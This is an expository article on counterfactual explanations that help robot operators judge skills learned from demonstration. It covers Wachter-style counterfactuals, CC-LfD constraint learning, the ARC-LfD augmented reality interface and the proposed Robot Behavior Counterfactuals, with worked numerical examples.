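# Counterfactual explanations for learned robot skills

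## Learned robot skills and counterfactual explanations

Some robot arms learn a task from an operator who guides them through it and must then judge whether they have learned it well enough to work on their own. For example, an operator might teach an arm to carry a cup over an obstacle and pour its contents into a bowl, and see it succeed once. If someone then moves the bowl further to the left and puts a box where the arm used to pass, she has to decide whether to let the robot run. She is probably not a roboticist, and she cannot interpret the numbers the robot has stored.

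A counterfactual explanation is one way to help with that decision. It states or shows what would have had to be different for a model to give another result. For example, if the bowl had been 5 cm closer, the arm would have reached it. The idea became popular in machine learning as a way to explain automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan. Since about 2020, roboticists have adapted it in the hope that operators who can see how a change would affect the robot's behavior will approve sound models and reject faulty ones.

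### Why a few good runs settle little

A skill model is what a robot has learned about how to do one task. The robot may store it as a few gripper waypoints, a neural network or a short program. The skill model supplies a policy, which is a function from what the robot senses to what it does next. For the pouring arm, the policy might take a camera image and the joint angles as input and output a velocity for each joint, many times a second. The skill model is valid if it makes the robot do the task as the operator requires in the settings where she will use it.

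In learning from demonstration, the robot builds the skill model from examples that a person gives by guiding or steering it. People make mistakes in these demonstrations. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) describe teachers who miss the puck while showing a robot arm how to play air hockey, or press the wrong button on the joystick. They explain that a robot that copies these mistakes learns the task wrongly. Even demonstrations without mistakes can leave out information. Mueller, Tabrez and Hayes observe in *Interactive Constrained Learning from Demonstration Using Visual Robot Behavior Counterfactuals* that demonstrations mostly convey movement. A requirement such as keeping the cup upright may therefore never reach the model unless the operator states it separately.

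A successful run is weak evidence that none of this has happened. If n independent runs all succeed, the exact two-sided 95% confidence interval for the true success rate has a lower bound of 0.025^(1/n). That is 2.5% after one run, 48% after five and 83.2% after twenty. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also gives 83.2% for twenty out of twenty. Mixed results are no more precise. *RoboLab* (2026), a benchmark that tests robot policies in simulation, puts the uncertainty after ten trials at about 30 percentage points either way when the success rate is near one half. Reducing it to ten points takes about 100 runs, more than most operators will watch. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) also gives about 100 runs for real robots.

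More runs would not fully solve the operator's problem. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) states the usual assumption behind such intervals, which is that each test environment is drawn independently from one fixed distribution and the interval describes average performance over that distribution. The rearranged table comes from a different distribution. According to *Physical AI*, bounds of this kind do not establish robustness to such shifts. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* makes the related point that support for claims about handling unseen objects depends on the number of objects tested rather than the number of runs. For the operator's purpose, a hundred pours into one bowl in one place are close to a single observation.

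### The standard formulation

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the formulation that later methods vary. They wrote for people on the receiving end of automated decisions. Their example is an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The applicant learns this without learning anything about the inside of the model. To find such a statement, one looks for the input x′ that minimises

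λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the trained model, x is the input it received, x′ is a candidate altered input, f(x′) is the model's output for that candidate, and y′ is the desired output. The squared term grows as the candidate's output gets further from the target. The function d measures how far the candidate is from the real input, and the positive number λ sets how much missing the target counts relative to moving away from x. Unlike training, which adjusts the model's weights to fit the data, this search keeps the weights fixed and changes the input.

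Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, then raise λ and solve again until the output is close enough to y′. They repeat the search from several random starting points because it can get stuck in a local minimum. They use the best result as the explanation, and the others can serve as alternatives.

Suppose a robot's model predicts the chance of grasping a mug as logistic(4 − 0.5x), where x is the mug's offset in centimetres from the spot where the operator demonstrated the grasp, and logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability. The mug stands at x = 10, so the prediction is logistic(−1), or 27%. Let the target y′ be 50% and let d be distance in centimetres. The prediction reaches 50% at x = 8, where 4 − 0.5x = 0, and is lower at every larger offset. The explanation is that the model would have predicted a 50% chance if the mug had been 2 cm closer to the demonstrated spot.

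The example also shows why λ has to rise. With probabilities written as fractions and λ at 20, the minimum is the mug's present position, because every centimetre of movement adds more to the distance term than it takes off the prediction term. At λ = 100 the search stops at 8.3 cm, where the predicted chance is 46%. At λ = 1,000 it stops within half a millimetre of 8 cm.

Two cautions apply especially to robots. First, the explanation depends on the target probability y′, which the operator must choose because the mathematics doesn't determine it. No operator would say a skill works if it drops the mug half the time, and if she sets y′ at 95%, the explanation becomes "about 8 cm closer". Second, the explanation describes only the model f. Wachter and colleagues say that a counterfactual describes what a system takes to be true, which may not match reality. If the real gripper slips whenever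 the handle faces away and the model ignores the handle, moving the mug will raise the predicted chance of success, but the mug may still fall.

### Choosing among counterfactuals

Many altered inputs usually reach the target, and researchers have proposed requirements for choosing among them. The counterfactual should be close to the real input. It should be plausible, meaning that the altered input could occur in the world that the model deals with. It should change few things, since people find short explanations easier to follow. And it should be actionable, so that it does not depend on changing what nobody can change, such as an applicant's age or the position of a shelf bolted to the wall. (The same literature uses "validity" for the bare requirement that the model's output really changes at x′. That has nothing to do with whether a skill model is valid.)

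Wachter and colleagues' test on data about law students shows how much these requirements matter. Their model predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, and they looked for the change that would bring each prediction to the average. They first used ordinary squared distance, with race fixed to one of its two recorded values. For a student with a grade-point average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the search returned a grade-point average of −1.6. Grade-point averages span a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a huge change in grades added little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues then added up the absolute changes instead of squaring them, and divided each by the typical spread of that variable in the data. With this distance, the search left the student's grade-point average at 3.7 and changed only the exam score, to 32.4.

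Even with a better distance function, the requirements can conflict. Suppose the mug has a sideways offset of 8 cm and a forward offset of 2 cm, and the prediction depends on their sum, which must fall from 10 to 8. The closest solution in a straight line reduces both offsets by 1 cm, which moves the mug 1.4 cm. The solution with the fewest changes reduces only one offset, by 2 cm. If the bowl occupies both of those places, the closest plausible solution is farther away. If the mug sits in a fixed holder, none of the three solutions is actionable.

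*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) handles one of these conflicts with a user-set weight between 0 and 1 that balances distance against the number of changed features. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) calls many of the criteria "not aligned and even contradictory" and concludes that somebody has to choose a trade-off. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) checked fourteen methods against a longer list of seven requirements and found that none addressed all seven.

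Some formal requirements for counterfactual explanations provably conflict. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that no method can meet three requirements at once: always return an explanation, build it only from values that differ from the current ones, and guarantee that those values change the outcome whatever the other features are. Their proof concerns classifiers with finitely many inputs and does not cover closeness or plausibility. It still bears on how an operator should read "the grasp works at 8 cm", which assumes that everything else stays the same. A method that guaranteed the change whatever the other features were would sometimes return no explanation.

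*Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) reports an exploratory online survey that did not settle the trade-off. Respondents chose between explanations from different methods, and no method was generally preferred, however much plausibility or actionability its designers had built in. Even a clear preference would be a poor guide to which explanation would help someone notice that a robot is faulty.

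### What changes when the model is a robot's

A loan model gives one answer for each application, whereas a robot's policy outputs continuous quantities, each of which changes what the robot senses next. This makes it unclear what should count as "another result". A joint velocity that differs in the third decimal place is a different output, but no operator cares about it. For reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, Gajcin and Dusparic distinguish three possible answers: another single action, another plan, or another policy. They remark that a passenger in a self-driving car is unlikely to ask why the steering angle changed slightly but may well ask why the car took this route. Early methods for game-playing agents nevertheless explained single actions, by altering the picture on the screen until the agent would choose another move.

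Closeness also becomes harder to define. A full cup and an empty cup under the same gripper may differ in only one number, but the arm has no motion that refills the cup. Gajcin and Dusparic therefore want distance to reflect how far apart two states are in execution as well as how much their features differ. *RACCER* (2023), which presents a method for reinforcement learning, adds that chance events can stop an agent from reaching the desired outcome even when it follows the right path. According to the paper, earlier methods borrowed the criteria of closeness and few changes from one-step prediction without accounting for this.

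Three things are open to change in a what-if question about a robot:

- The scene. The operator asks what the present skill model would do if the bowl stood elsewhere or a box blocked the way. This is nearest to the loan example, because the model stays fixed and its input changes.
- The skill model itself. She asks what the arm would do on the same table if she added or removed a constraint, a yes-or-no condition such as keeping the cup upright. Mueller and colleagues propose to overlay the resulting motions on her view of the real table, under the name Robot Behavior Counterfactuals.
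- The goal or reward. She asks what the robot would do if it pursued another aim, or if the reward, the score that training maximises, put more weight on care and less on speed. Gajcin and Dusparic imagine a robot taxi that takes a detour to collect a second passenger. Had its goal been to deliver the first, it would have taken the shorter road.

Wachter and colleagues' formula applies directly when the counterfactual changes the scene. A new constraint, however, changes f, which the formula holds fixed. To apply the formula to constraints or reward weights, one has to treat them as inputs to a larger function that includes the learning or planning step. The robot may then have to relearn or replan for each trial value of x′, which is slow.

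The question can also run in the opposite direction. A rejected loan applicant wants to know what would lead to approval, while an operator who has just watched a successful run has more use for the nearest change that would make it fail. In the invented example, the predicted chance of success is 73% with the mug at 6 cm and falls to 50% when the mug is 2 cm further out. If mugs on the operator's table are routinely 5 cm out of place, she has a reason to reject the model that the successful run did not reveal.

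### The same event, or a new input

The question "What would the robot have done?" can be about an intervention or a counterfactual. These are two levels of the ladder of causal questions devised by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose work on causation most of this literature cites. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) applies the ladder to robots. An intervention question is about what will happen if a variable is set to a new value. A counterfactual question is about what would have happened on a particular occasion, given what did happen, if that variable had been different but the world and the chance events had otherwise been the same.

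In the mug example, the chance that a new attempt will succeed can differ from the chance that a failed attempt would have succeeded under the same change. Suppose a grasp succeeds whenever 4 − 0.5x + u is greater than zero, where u represents hidden conditions that vary between attempts, such as sensor noise or a damp handle. If u follows the standard logistic distribution, this reproduces the earlier predictions exactly. A new attempt at 8 cm has a 50% chance of success. But if the robot has already tried at 10 cm and failed, u cannot have been above 1 on that attempt. Given that limit, the chance that the same attempt would have succeeded at 8 cm is only 32%. The method is to infer the hidden conditions from what happened, change one factor, and work out the result under those same conditions.

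The causal answer depends on an assumption about where the random events in a run come from and whether they would stay the same if the mug moved. Wachter and colleagues deliberately avoid such assumptions. They treat the variables as independent and use no causal model, arguing that an accurate one is hard to build and harder to explain to a layperson. Mueller and colleagues describe most counterfactuals in machine learning as aids for seeing how inputs affect outputs, which need not reveal the mechanism. For an operator deciding about tomorrow's table, the input-change question is usually the right one. The causal question matters when she wants to know why a particular run failed, and it is easiest to answer in a simulator that can replay the same random events.

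Some methods for training robots are also called "counterfactual". In Sagheb and Losey's method, the robot learns from actions similar to the demonstrated ones that the teacher may have meant instead. In other methods, the teacher repeats a demonstration after something has changed. These methods help the robot learn, but they don't give the operator a basis for judging the learned skill.

### How to tell whether an explanation helped

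Experiments with people use some mix of five measures. Accept-or-reject accuracy is the share of skill models that participants correctly judge as valid or invalid, in a mixed set where the experimenters know which are valid. To test prediction, experimenters ask participants what the robot will do in a new situation that they have not watched. Satisfaction is how useful or clear participants find the explanation. Trust is how far they say they would rely on the robot, usually on a standard questionnaire. Workload is how much effort they say the task took.

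In the study that Mueller and colleagues planned, participants would decide whether a changed set of constraints leads to success. They would also rate trust, usefulness and explainability, with the hypothesis that richer displays would raise trust. More trust is an improvement only if the skill model is reliable. A vivid animation of a smooth pour can raise both trust in a model and satisfaction with it, even if the robot will spill the next cup. Low workload is good in itself, but it can also mean that a person is approving everything at a glance.

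Prediction comes closer to testing whether an operator can judge a skill model's validity, because she can't responsibly approve a motion she can't foresee. But she may predict the arm's path perfectly and miss that it tips the cup too early, or predict well in the scenes the experimenters chose and never think of the one where the model fails. Only the accept-or-reject task has her judge whether the model is valid and compares her answer with the truth. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections still need separate counts, because a single percentage can mislead. If nine of ten skill models are valid, someone who approves all ten scores 90% despite missing the invalid one.

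## Teaching a robot arm by demonstration and editing the skill with constraints

The what-if displays that Mueller and colleagues proposed need a skill model that the robot can rebuild quickly whenever the operator changes a constraint. They took that model from Concept Constrained Learning from Demonstration (CC-LfD), an algorithm that Carl Mueller, Jeff Venicx and Bradley Hayes introduced in *Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration and Skill Repair Using Conceptual Constraints* (2018). Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues then built an augmented reality interface on top of it in *ARC-LfD* (2021). The algorithm determines which what-if questions the interface can answer and how far an operator can rely on the answers.

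### From demonstrations to keyframes

The operator moves the arm by hand through the task several times while the robot records the path of its gripper. As she does so, she marks when a constraint has to hold. In the pouring task, she might mark "cup upright" from the moment the arm lifts the cup until the cup is over the bowl. *Abstract Constraints for Safe and Robust Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Mueller, 2020) describes a simple speech interface for this, which recognises keywords and one-word commands. The robot stores each constraint as a function that checks the current state of the robot and its surroundings.

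Demonstrations run at different speeds, so the fifth recorded point may belong to the lift in one and to the pour in another. CC-LfD aligns them with dynamic time warping, a standard method for matching sequences with different timing. The method pairs the points of two sequences in order, with repeats allowed, so that the total distance between paired points is as small as possible. Suppose a quick demonstration has gripper heights of 0, 10, 20 and 10 cm, and a slow one has 0, 0, 10, 20, 20 and 10 cm. Pairing the second point of each would compare 10 cm with 0 cm. Dynamic time warping pairs the quick demonstration's 0 with both zeros and its 20 with both twenties, for a total distance of zero.

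The algorithm then combines the constraint annotations across the aligned demonstrations with a logical AND. If the operator marked "upright" in one demonstration and "above the obstacle" in another at the same stage, the gripper would have to satisfy both. Luebbers and colleagues' one-line description of this step could also mean that a constraint is kept only if every demonstration includes it, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper's report that a single annotated demonstration can repair a skill.

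Next, the algorithm groups the aligned points into consecutive clusters. One cluster might contain the points from every demonstration where the cup passes over the obstacle. The algorithm fits a probability distribution to each cluster to produce a keyframe, which describes where the gripper tends to be and how it tends to be turned at that stage of the task. An earlier workshop paper, Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues' *Augmented Reality Interface for Constrained Learning from Demonstration*, specifies Gaussian kernel density estimation for this step. This technique places a small bell curve on each demonstrated point and adds the curves together, so positions are likely near many demonstrated points and very unlikely far from all of them.

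A model built this way can fail even if every demonstration succeeded. Suppose half of the demonstrations pass to the left of a vase and half to the right, so the distributions have a peak on each side. If the robot draws a position on the left from one keyframe and a position on the right from the next, the arm may hit the vase as it crosses. The workshop paper proposes an experiment on this kind of failure, using demonstrations that each complete the task but vary so much that the combined model fails.

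Some neighbouring keyframes are almost identical. This can make the arm double back, because a position drawn from the later keyframe may lie behind one drawn from the earlier. The algorithm therefore measures how much the distributions of consecutive keyframes differ and deletes keyframes where the difference is below a threshold. It always keeps boundary keyframes, where the set of constraints changes. In the pouring task, one boundary keyframe marks the point where the cup no longer has to be upright.

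### Rejecting samples that break a constraint

The distributions still reflect every demonstration, including any in which the operator let the cup tilt. The algorithm corrects this by rejection sampling. It draws random samples from each keyframe's distribution, discards those that violate that keyframe's constraints, and fits a new distribution to the rest. To perform the skill, the robot draws one waypoint that satisfies the constraints from each keyframe in order, and a motion planner works out how to move the joints between waypoints.

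Rejection sampling can only choose among positions that the demonstrations made reasonably likely. Suppose a robot has to push a box into a slot, and the operator's demonstrations cover all angles between 0° and 90° evenly. A constraint that requires an angle between 80° and 90° keeps about one sample in nine. If she had only demonstrated angles between 0° and 20°, and each bell curve had a standard deviation of 5°, the nearest acceptable angle would be at least twelve standard deviations from any demonstration. The algorithm would in practice never draw an acceptable angle, so the operator would have to demonstrate one.

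Mueller, Venicx and Hayes report that CC-LfD can repair a skill with as little as one annotated demonstration, without anyone first finding and removing the poor demonstrations. They also give evidence that constraints can adapt demonstrations from a related task, so the robot needs few new ones. According to Mueller, CC-LfD needs far fewer demonstrations than the standard keyframe method to produce robust skills. This is plausible because one "upright" annotation removes tilted samples no matter which demonstration they came from. These findings are about how efficiently the robot learns, and an operator would still need some way to tell a repaired skill from a faulty one.

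She also can't assume that the robot will respect a constraint throughout the motion. Mueller points out that the motion planner ignores the constraints while it connects the waypoints, so the cup may be upright at two consecutive waypoints and tip in between. To limit this, the keyframes have to be closer together, which conflicts with the step that deletes near-duplicates.

### Editing constraints through a headset

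In the original version of CC-LfD, a programmer defined the constraints in advance, and the operator had to switch them on and off while moving the arm, without being able to see them. Luebbers and colleagues call this "unintuitive and difficult" in their workshop paper. Mueller and colleagues add that the operator found out how a new constraint had changed the skill only when the robot performed it.

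ARC-LfD (Augmented Reality for Constrained Learning from Demonstration) lets the operator add and change constraints after the demonstrations. She wears a HoloLens, a Microsoft headset that overlays holograms on her view of the real table. Luebbers and colleagues chose a headset over a tablet because it leaves her hands free for the robot and gives her better depth perception. Because she sees the planned motion among the actual objects, nobody has to build a virtual copy of the workspace.

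The headset shows one gripper hologram for each keyframe, at a waypoint drawn at random from that keyframe's distribution. The holograms run from green to grey to show their order. When the operator selects a keyframe that has a constraint, a translucent purple shape appears to show what the constraint requires. Luebbers and colleagues implemented three types:

| Constraint | What it requires of the gripper | Hologram | What the operator can adjust |
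|---|---|---|---|
| Height | Stay above or below a given height | A flat plane with arrows towards the permitted side | The height and the permitted side |
| Orientation | Keep a given rotation, within a tolerance | A cone and a fan on the gripper | The rotation and the tolerance angle |
| Over-under | Stay above a given spot, within a radius | A cylinder around the spot | The position and the radius |

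A gripper hologram turns bright red if its waypoint breaks a constraint that applies to it. For example, if the operator requires the gripper to be above the bowl at a certain keyframe and the sampled waypoint is outside the cylinder, she sees a red gripper beside the cylinder.

To change a constraint, she uses a pinching gesture to pick a type from a menu floating above the robot. The trajectory disappears, leaving only the constraint's hologram, which she can adjust against the real objects, for instance by placing the cylinder over the bowl. She confirms it, chooses the keyframes it should apply to and presses "Send to Robot". The algorithm repeats the rejection sampling and refitting with the new constraints, and the headset displays the new waypoints. She can repeat these steps as often as she likes before she lets the arm move.

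Each round answers a what-if question about the skill model: where would the gripper go if this constraint applied here? But red marks only violations of constraints that someone has entered. If a box now stands in the arm's path and the operator hasn't added a constraint to avoid it, every hologram can stay green or grey even when one of them is inside the box, and she has to notice that herself. She may miss a collision with the elbow altogether, because the holograms show only the gripper. They also show only the waypoints, and ARC-LfD leaves execution to CC-LfD, so the robot could still spill something between two waypoints even if no hologram is red. Luebbers and colleagues present ARC-LfD as a "safer-by-construction" alternative to policies that a robot learns end to end, but it ensures only that the waypoints comply with the constraints the operator thought to add.

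Some evidence suggests that people can spot collisions in a display like this. Luebbers and colleagues cite an experiment by Rosen and colleagues in which augmented reality displays of possible arm trajectories made participants faster and more accurate at identifying collisions with objects. That experiment used a different system, and collisions are probably among the easier faults to see.

### Three case studies

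Luebbers and colleagues tested ARC-LfD on three tasks with a Sawyer, a robot arm made by Rethink Robotics. For each task, the user gave eight demonstrations by moving the arm by hand, then adapted the skill to two different arrangements of the table by editing constraints, without further demonstrations.

In the first task, the robot had to put a rectangular object into a crate of nearly the same size, so a wrong angle would cause a collision. The user had deliberately varied the object's orientation across the demonstrations. For each crate orientation, horizontal and vertical, the user applied a matching orientation constraint to the last few keyframes. The robot placed the object without a collision in both cases.

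The second task was to carry an object from the right side of the table to the left. The table was empty at first, then the researchers put a stack of foam blocks halfway across. The user added a height constraint, and the robot lifted the object over the stack. A motion planner would ordinarily need a simulated copy of the obstacle to avoid it, but here a horizontal plane was enough.

In the third task, the robot poured the contents of a cup into a bowl, which stood near the front of the table in one arrangement and further back in the other. The user applied an over-under constraint to specify where the pouring should begin, and the robot poured successfully at both positions.

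The process took 120 seconds per skill on average, including viewing the skill, creating and applying the constraint, rebuilding the model, and viewing and approving the result, but not the eight demonstrations. If the bowl has moved, two minutes compares well with teaching the skill again. Luebbers and colleagues add that the original demonstrations have to vary enough for the crate and pouring tasks. This is because rejection sampling needs some samples near the new angle or the new bowl.

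The user in all three case studies was a member of the research team. This person knew what each constraint does to the model and could plan the demonstrations with the later changes in mind, as the varied orientations in the crate task suggest. The studies show that the system works when an expert uses it, but not whether a novice would choose the right constraint. Luebbers and colleagues describe the outcomes as successes without giving a success rate over repeated runs, so the case studies provide little evidence of how reliable the edited skills were.

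The case studies have a more basic problem as evidence on whether what-if displays improve people's judgement. Each ended with a sound skill that the user was right to approve. Nobody had to reject a faulty skill after viewing its holograms, so nobody could wrongly accept one.

The experiment planned in the workshop paper would have asked outside participants to repair a faulty skill by giving one annotated demonstration. To help them, they would have had a verbal description of the constraints, a picture on a flat screen or holograms in a headset. The planned measures were whether the repaired skill completed the task and how usable participants found the interface. These would test whether the headset helps people teach a robot, but not directly whether they can recognise a model that the robot has learned badly.

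Luebbers (2024), in *Spatially-Grounded Communication for Mental Model Alignment in Human-Robot Teams*, describes the display as a debugging step before the robot moves. He leaves it to the human to decide whether something is wrong, assuming that the human knows the task better than the robot does. That assumption is fair for pouring, but an operator can know exactly how to pour and still not realise that a row of well-placed grippers doesn't show what happens between them.

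### One version at a time

ARC-LfD displays only one version of the skill. Mueller and colleagues note that the user therefore has to work out for herself which constraints might be needed, and can't compare the effects of different ones. To find out whether a tilt tolerance of 10° would work better than 20°, she has to rebuild the skill with one value, remember where the grippers were, and then rebuild it with the other.

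Even with a perfect memory, she could misjudge the effect of a new constraint. The headset shows randomly drawn waypoints, so two successive displays can differ when the constraint had no effect. If the gripper shifts by 3 cm, she may conclude that the new constraint matters, although another draw from the old model might have shifted it just as far.

The number of versions also grows quickly. Three constraints that can each be on or off give eight versions of a skill. At two minutes per edit, she would need about 14 minutes to see the other seven, before trying different heights or tolerances or applying the constraints to other keyframes. Most operators would view far fewer and imagine the rest.

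Mueller was developing a version of CC-LfD that derives constraints from the demonstrations. In a pouring task, it might separate the upright poses from the pouring poses, then use the average orientation in each group as the required rotation and the spread around it as the tolerance. The operator would then not have to think of the constraint, but she would still need to see how the skill behaves with and without it. To show this, Mueller and colleagues overlaid the alternatives in a single view.

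## Robot Behavior Counterfactuals in augmented reality

Mueller and colleagues described this overlay in a 2021 paper for a workshop on making robot programming accessible. They call each alternative a Robot Behavior Counterfactual. It consists of the skill model that CC-LfD would produce under different constraints and a picture of the resulting motion, which the headset would show alongside the current version's motion. The paper sets out a design and an experiment to test it, which had not yet been run.

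### What the idea takes from explainable AI

Mueller and colleagues illustrate counterfactuals with someone who burns their mouth on hot tea and would not have done so without the tea. They also describe contrastive examples, where a person changes a model's inputs to find out which ones affect the output. In practice, Robot Behavior Counterfactuals work much like contrastive examples, since the operator changes something and compares the results.

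In a Robot Behavior Counterfactual, the user changes the constraints on a skill, so each alternative is a newly learned model. The output is a whole trajectory, which the user has to interpret by eye. The method shows the result of a proposed change, unlike a counterfactual explanation of a loan decision, which searches for a change that would produce a desired outcome. It uses no target output or measure of closeness.

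Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work in which robots use counterfactuals in their own reasoning about what a tool can do or how to navigate. In Mueller and colleagues' system, counterfactuals would serve only the operator, who has to work out whether the skill model is valid.

### Five steps, several versions at once

The interaction would go as follows:

1. The operator demonstrates the task, with or without some constraints, and CC-LfD builds an initial model.
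2. The headset displays the motion she can expect from that model.
3. She proposes changes. She can add a constraint, remove one or adjust it, for example by raising a height limit.
4. The system builds a model for each proposal, may check whether it would succeed, and displays the resulting motions.
5. The robot performs the version she chooses.

She can repeat steps 2 to 4 as often as she likes, as in ARC-LfD, but she could now compare three tilt tolerances in a single round.

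Mueller and colleagues illustrate the overlay with a pouring task. The robot's current path, in black, ends with the cup in the wrong place, so the contents miss the bowl. The operator adds a constraint that centres the cup over the bowl, shown in purple. An orange path then appears that ends with the cup in the right place.

The new system would need to rebuild several models at once and plan a motion for each quickly enough to display it. It would also animate the gripper between waypoints in simulation, and its motion plans would have to satisfy the constraints along the whole path. The operator could then see a cup tip between two waypoints, which ARC-LfD can't show her. This only helps if the robot then executes the plan she watched.

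The operator would still have to think of the right change. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the system could also show what happens when a constraint is removed, but in their five steps the operator proposes every alternative.

### Behavior Verification Indicators

A motion can satisfy every constraint and still fail. The robot may keep the cup upright all the way to the bowl but still spill half the rice on the table. Mueller and colleagues therefore propose a second kind of display, Behavior Verification Indicators. The system would simulate the motion, check the outcome and mark it in the operator's view. For instance, a green box could appear around the bowl if the simulated rice landed in it.

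Mueller and colleagues argue that a condition such as "the contents reach the bowl" is hard to turn into the yes-or-no test that CC-LfD needs for a constraint, and that some signs of success can't guide planning. This is probably because the algorithm draws a gripper pose from one keyframe and has to keep or discard it immediately. It can check "cup upright" from that pose alone, but where the rice lands depends on the poses that follow, the speed of the tilt and how full the cup is. To test that condition, the algorithm would have to complete the motion and simulate the pour before judging the sample.

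The system computes an indicator only after it has a complete motion, so this problem doesn't arise. But an indicator doesn't change the model. A red mark shows the operator that a version fails, and she has to find the constraint that fixes it.

The colours could cause confusion because ARC-LfD already uses green for the early keyframes of a motion and red for broken constraints. A green gripper would mean "early", while a green box around the bowl would mean "success".

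### An example with two height limits

Suppose the cup passes over an obstacle at one keyframe, where the gripper heights are normally distributed with a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 5 cm. The operator is unsure how much clearance she needs, so she asks for two alternatives, one with a gripper height of at least 25 cm and one with at least 35 cm.

CC-LfD discards every sample below the limit. If the limit is a standard deviations above the mean, the share it keeps is 1 − Φ(a), where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a. The average height of the samples it keeps is

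20 + 5 × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a))

where φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a. For the 25 cm limit, a is 1. The algorithm keeps about 16% of samples, and their average height is 27.6 cm. For the 35 cm limit, a is 3. It keeps about 1 sample in 740, and the average is 36.4 cm. To collect 100 acceptable samples, it would need about 630 draws in the first case and 74,000 in the second.

In the headset, the operator would see three grippers above the obstacle, typically near 20, 28 and 36 cm. If the gripper has to reach 24 cm to clear the obstacle, she can see that the current version will usually hit it and that both alternatives will clear it. She can also see that with the 35 cm limit, the robot lifts the cup much higher than necessary, so she can choose the 25 cm version.

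If the obstacle were taller and only the 35 cm version cleared it, the picture could mislead her. It would show the gripper hovering just above its limit, as in the 25 cm version, without indicating that the demonstrations hardly support that height. Suppose she gave eight demonstrations, as in the ARC-LfD case studies, and each is an independent draw from the distribution. The chance that at least one reached 25 cm is 75%, but for 35 cm it is about 1%. The robot would almost certainly move where she never guided it, at a height that depends on the assumed shape of the bell curve, so she would do better to demonstrate a higher lift.

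Mueller and colleagues note that an operator may know which restriction the robot needs without knowing whether it is feasible for the current model. The share of samples kept would help the operator judge this, but their design doesn't display it, even though the algorithm already has to count those samples.

Seeing both versions could also reveal side effects. CC-LfD keeps or discards whole poses, so anything that accompanied height in the demonstrations will accompany it in the new model. Suppose the cup's tilt averaged 5° in the demonstrations, with a standard deviation of 4° and a correlation of 0.6 with height. If height and tilt are jointly normal, the 25 cm limit raises the average tilt to 8.7° and the 35 cm limit to 12.9°. The operator asked only for clearance, but the added tilt makes the cup more likely to spill. If she notices, she can add an upright constraint before the robot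 moves.

### The planned experiment

Mueller and colleagues planned to compare four interfaces:

| Condition | What participants would see |
|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | Constraints added on a tablet, then the robot performing the skill |
| 2. ARC-LfD | The updated skill in the headset after each change of constraints |
| 3. ARC-LfD with Robot Behavior Counterfactuals | The versions that result from several proposed changes, side by side, to accept or reject |
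| 4. The same with Behavior Verification Indicators | The same versions, with marks for predicted success or failure |

Each participant would use only one interface, so that practice with one could not affect results with another. Participants would receive skill models the robot had already learned and decide whether the updated constraints would make the skill succeed.

The planned study had three tasks. In the first, the robot carries a full cup over an obstacle and pours the contents into a bowl. In the second, it places a lid on the centre of an object without knocking over the obstacles on either side. In the third, it puts an object into a cubby, which works only if the object is turned the right way. Mueller and colleagues say all three tasks come from the ARC-LfD case studies, but the lid task isn't among those Luebbers and colleagues reported.

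Participants would complete surveys before and after the tasks. Mueller and colleagues chose two existing questionnaires, the HRI Trust Scale and the Dyadic Trust Scale, to measure trust and reliability. Other scales would measure how useful the system seemed, how well participants understood it, how aware they were of the situation, and how closely their picture of it matched the robot's.

The study had three hypotheses. The first was that all the augmented reality conditions would do better than the baseline on every measure. The second was that the two conditions with Robot Behavior Counterfactuals would score higher than the others on explainability, trust and reliability, because they convey more information. The third was that the condition with indicators would score highest on trust, reliability and usefulness, because participants would find out whether the robot had learned the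 task.

No results from this experiment appear to have been published. Tabrez's *Publications* list, which runs to 2025, includes the proposal as a workshop paper but no later study of it. *Augmented Reality and Proxy Grippers Improve Demonstration-based Robot Skill Learning*, by Mueller, Luebbers and colleagues (2023), proposed a different experiment, in which participants would teach a robot by moving its arm, by using a pair of tracked tongs, or by using the tongs while a hologram of the arm follows them. With the hologram, participants could replay a demonstration and reject it, but they would be judging their own demonstration before the robot had learned from it. Luebbers's 2024 thesis covers ARC-LfD with the same three case studies as before and has no study of the counterfactuals.

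There is no evidence yet on whether Robot Behavior Counterfactuals help anyone. The problems described next are inferences about the design, based on how CC-LfD and ARC-LfD work and on the published plan.

### Differences that arise by chance

If the new system drew its waypoints at random, as ARC-LfD does, the versions it shows side by side would still differ partly by chance. In the height example, two waypoints drawn from the same unconstrained keyframe differ by 5.6 cm on average.

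The overlays could also show the opposite of a constraint's real effect. Suppose she asks for a height of at least 18 cm, which keeps 66% of the samples and raises their average to 22.8 cm. The unconstrained gripper can appear above the constrained one only if its waypoint is also above 18 cm, in which case either gripper is equally likely to be higher. The height constraint would therefore seem to have lowered the gripper in half of 66%, or 33%, of comparisons. With the 25 cm limit, this would happen in only 8% of comparisons, so the problem is worst for mild constraints, whose effects are already the hardest to see.

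The display could use the same random draw for both versions. If the current version shows its median height of 20 cm, the 25 cm version would then show its own median, about 27 cm. This would also bring the display closer to a counterfactual in Pearl's sense, where chance events stay the same and only one factor changes. Alternatively, the display could show ten or twenty draws from each version, though a view with several versions would soon become crowded. Mueller and colleagues don't discuss either option.

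### The return of simulation

Luebbers and colleagues point out that checking a skill in simulation requires a highly accurate model of the environment, and building one can be a technical project in itself. ARC-LfD avoids that work, but the animations and indicators would require some of it. To predict whether the rice reaches the bowl, the system needs the bowl's position and shape, the amount of rice in the cup and a model of how rice flows.

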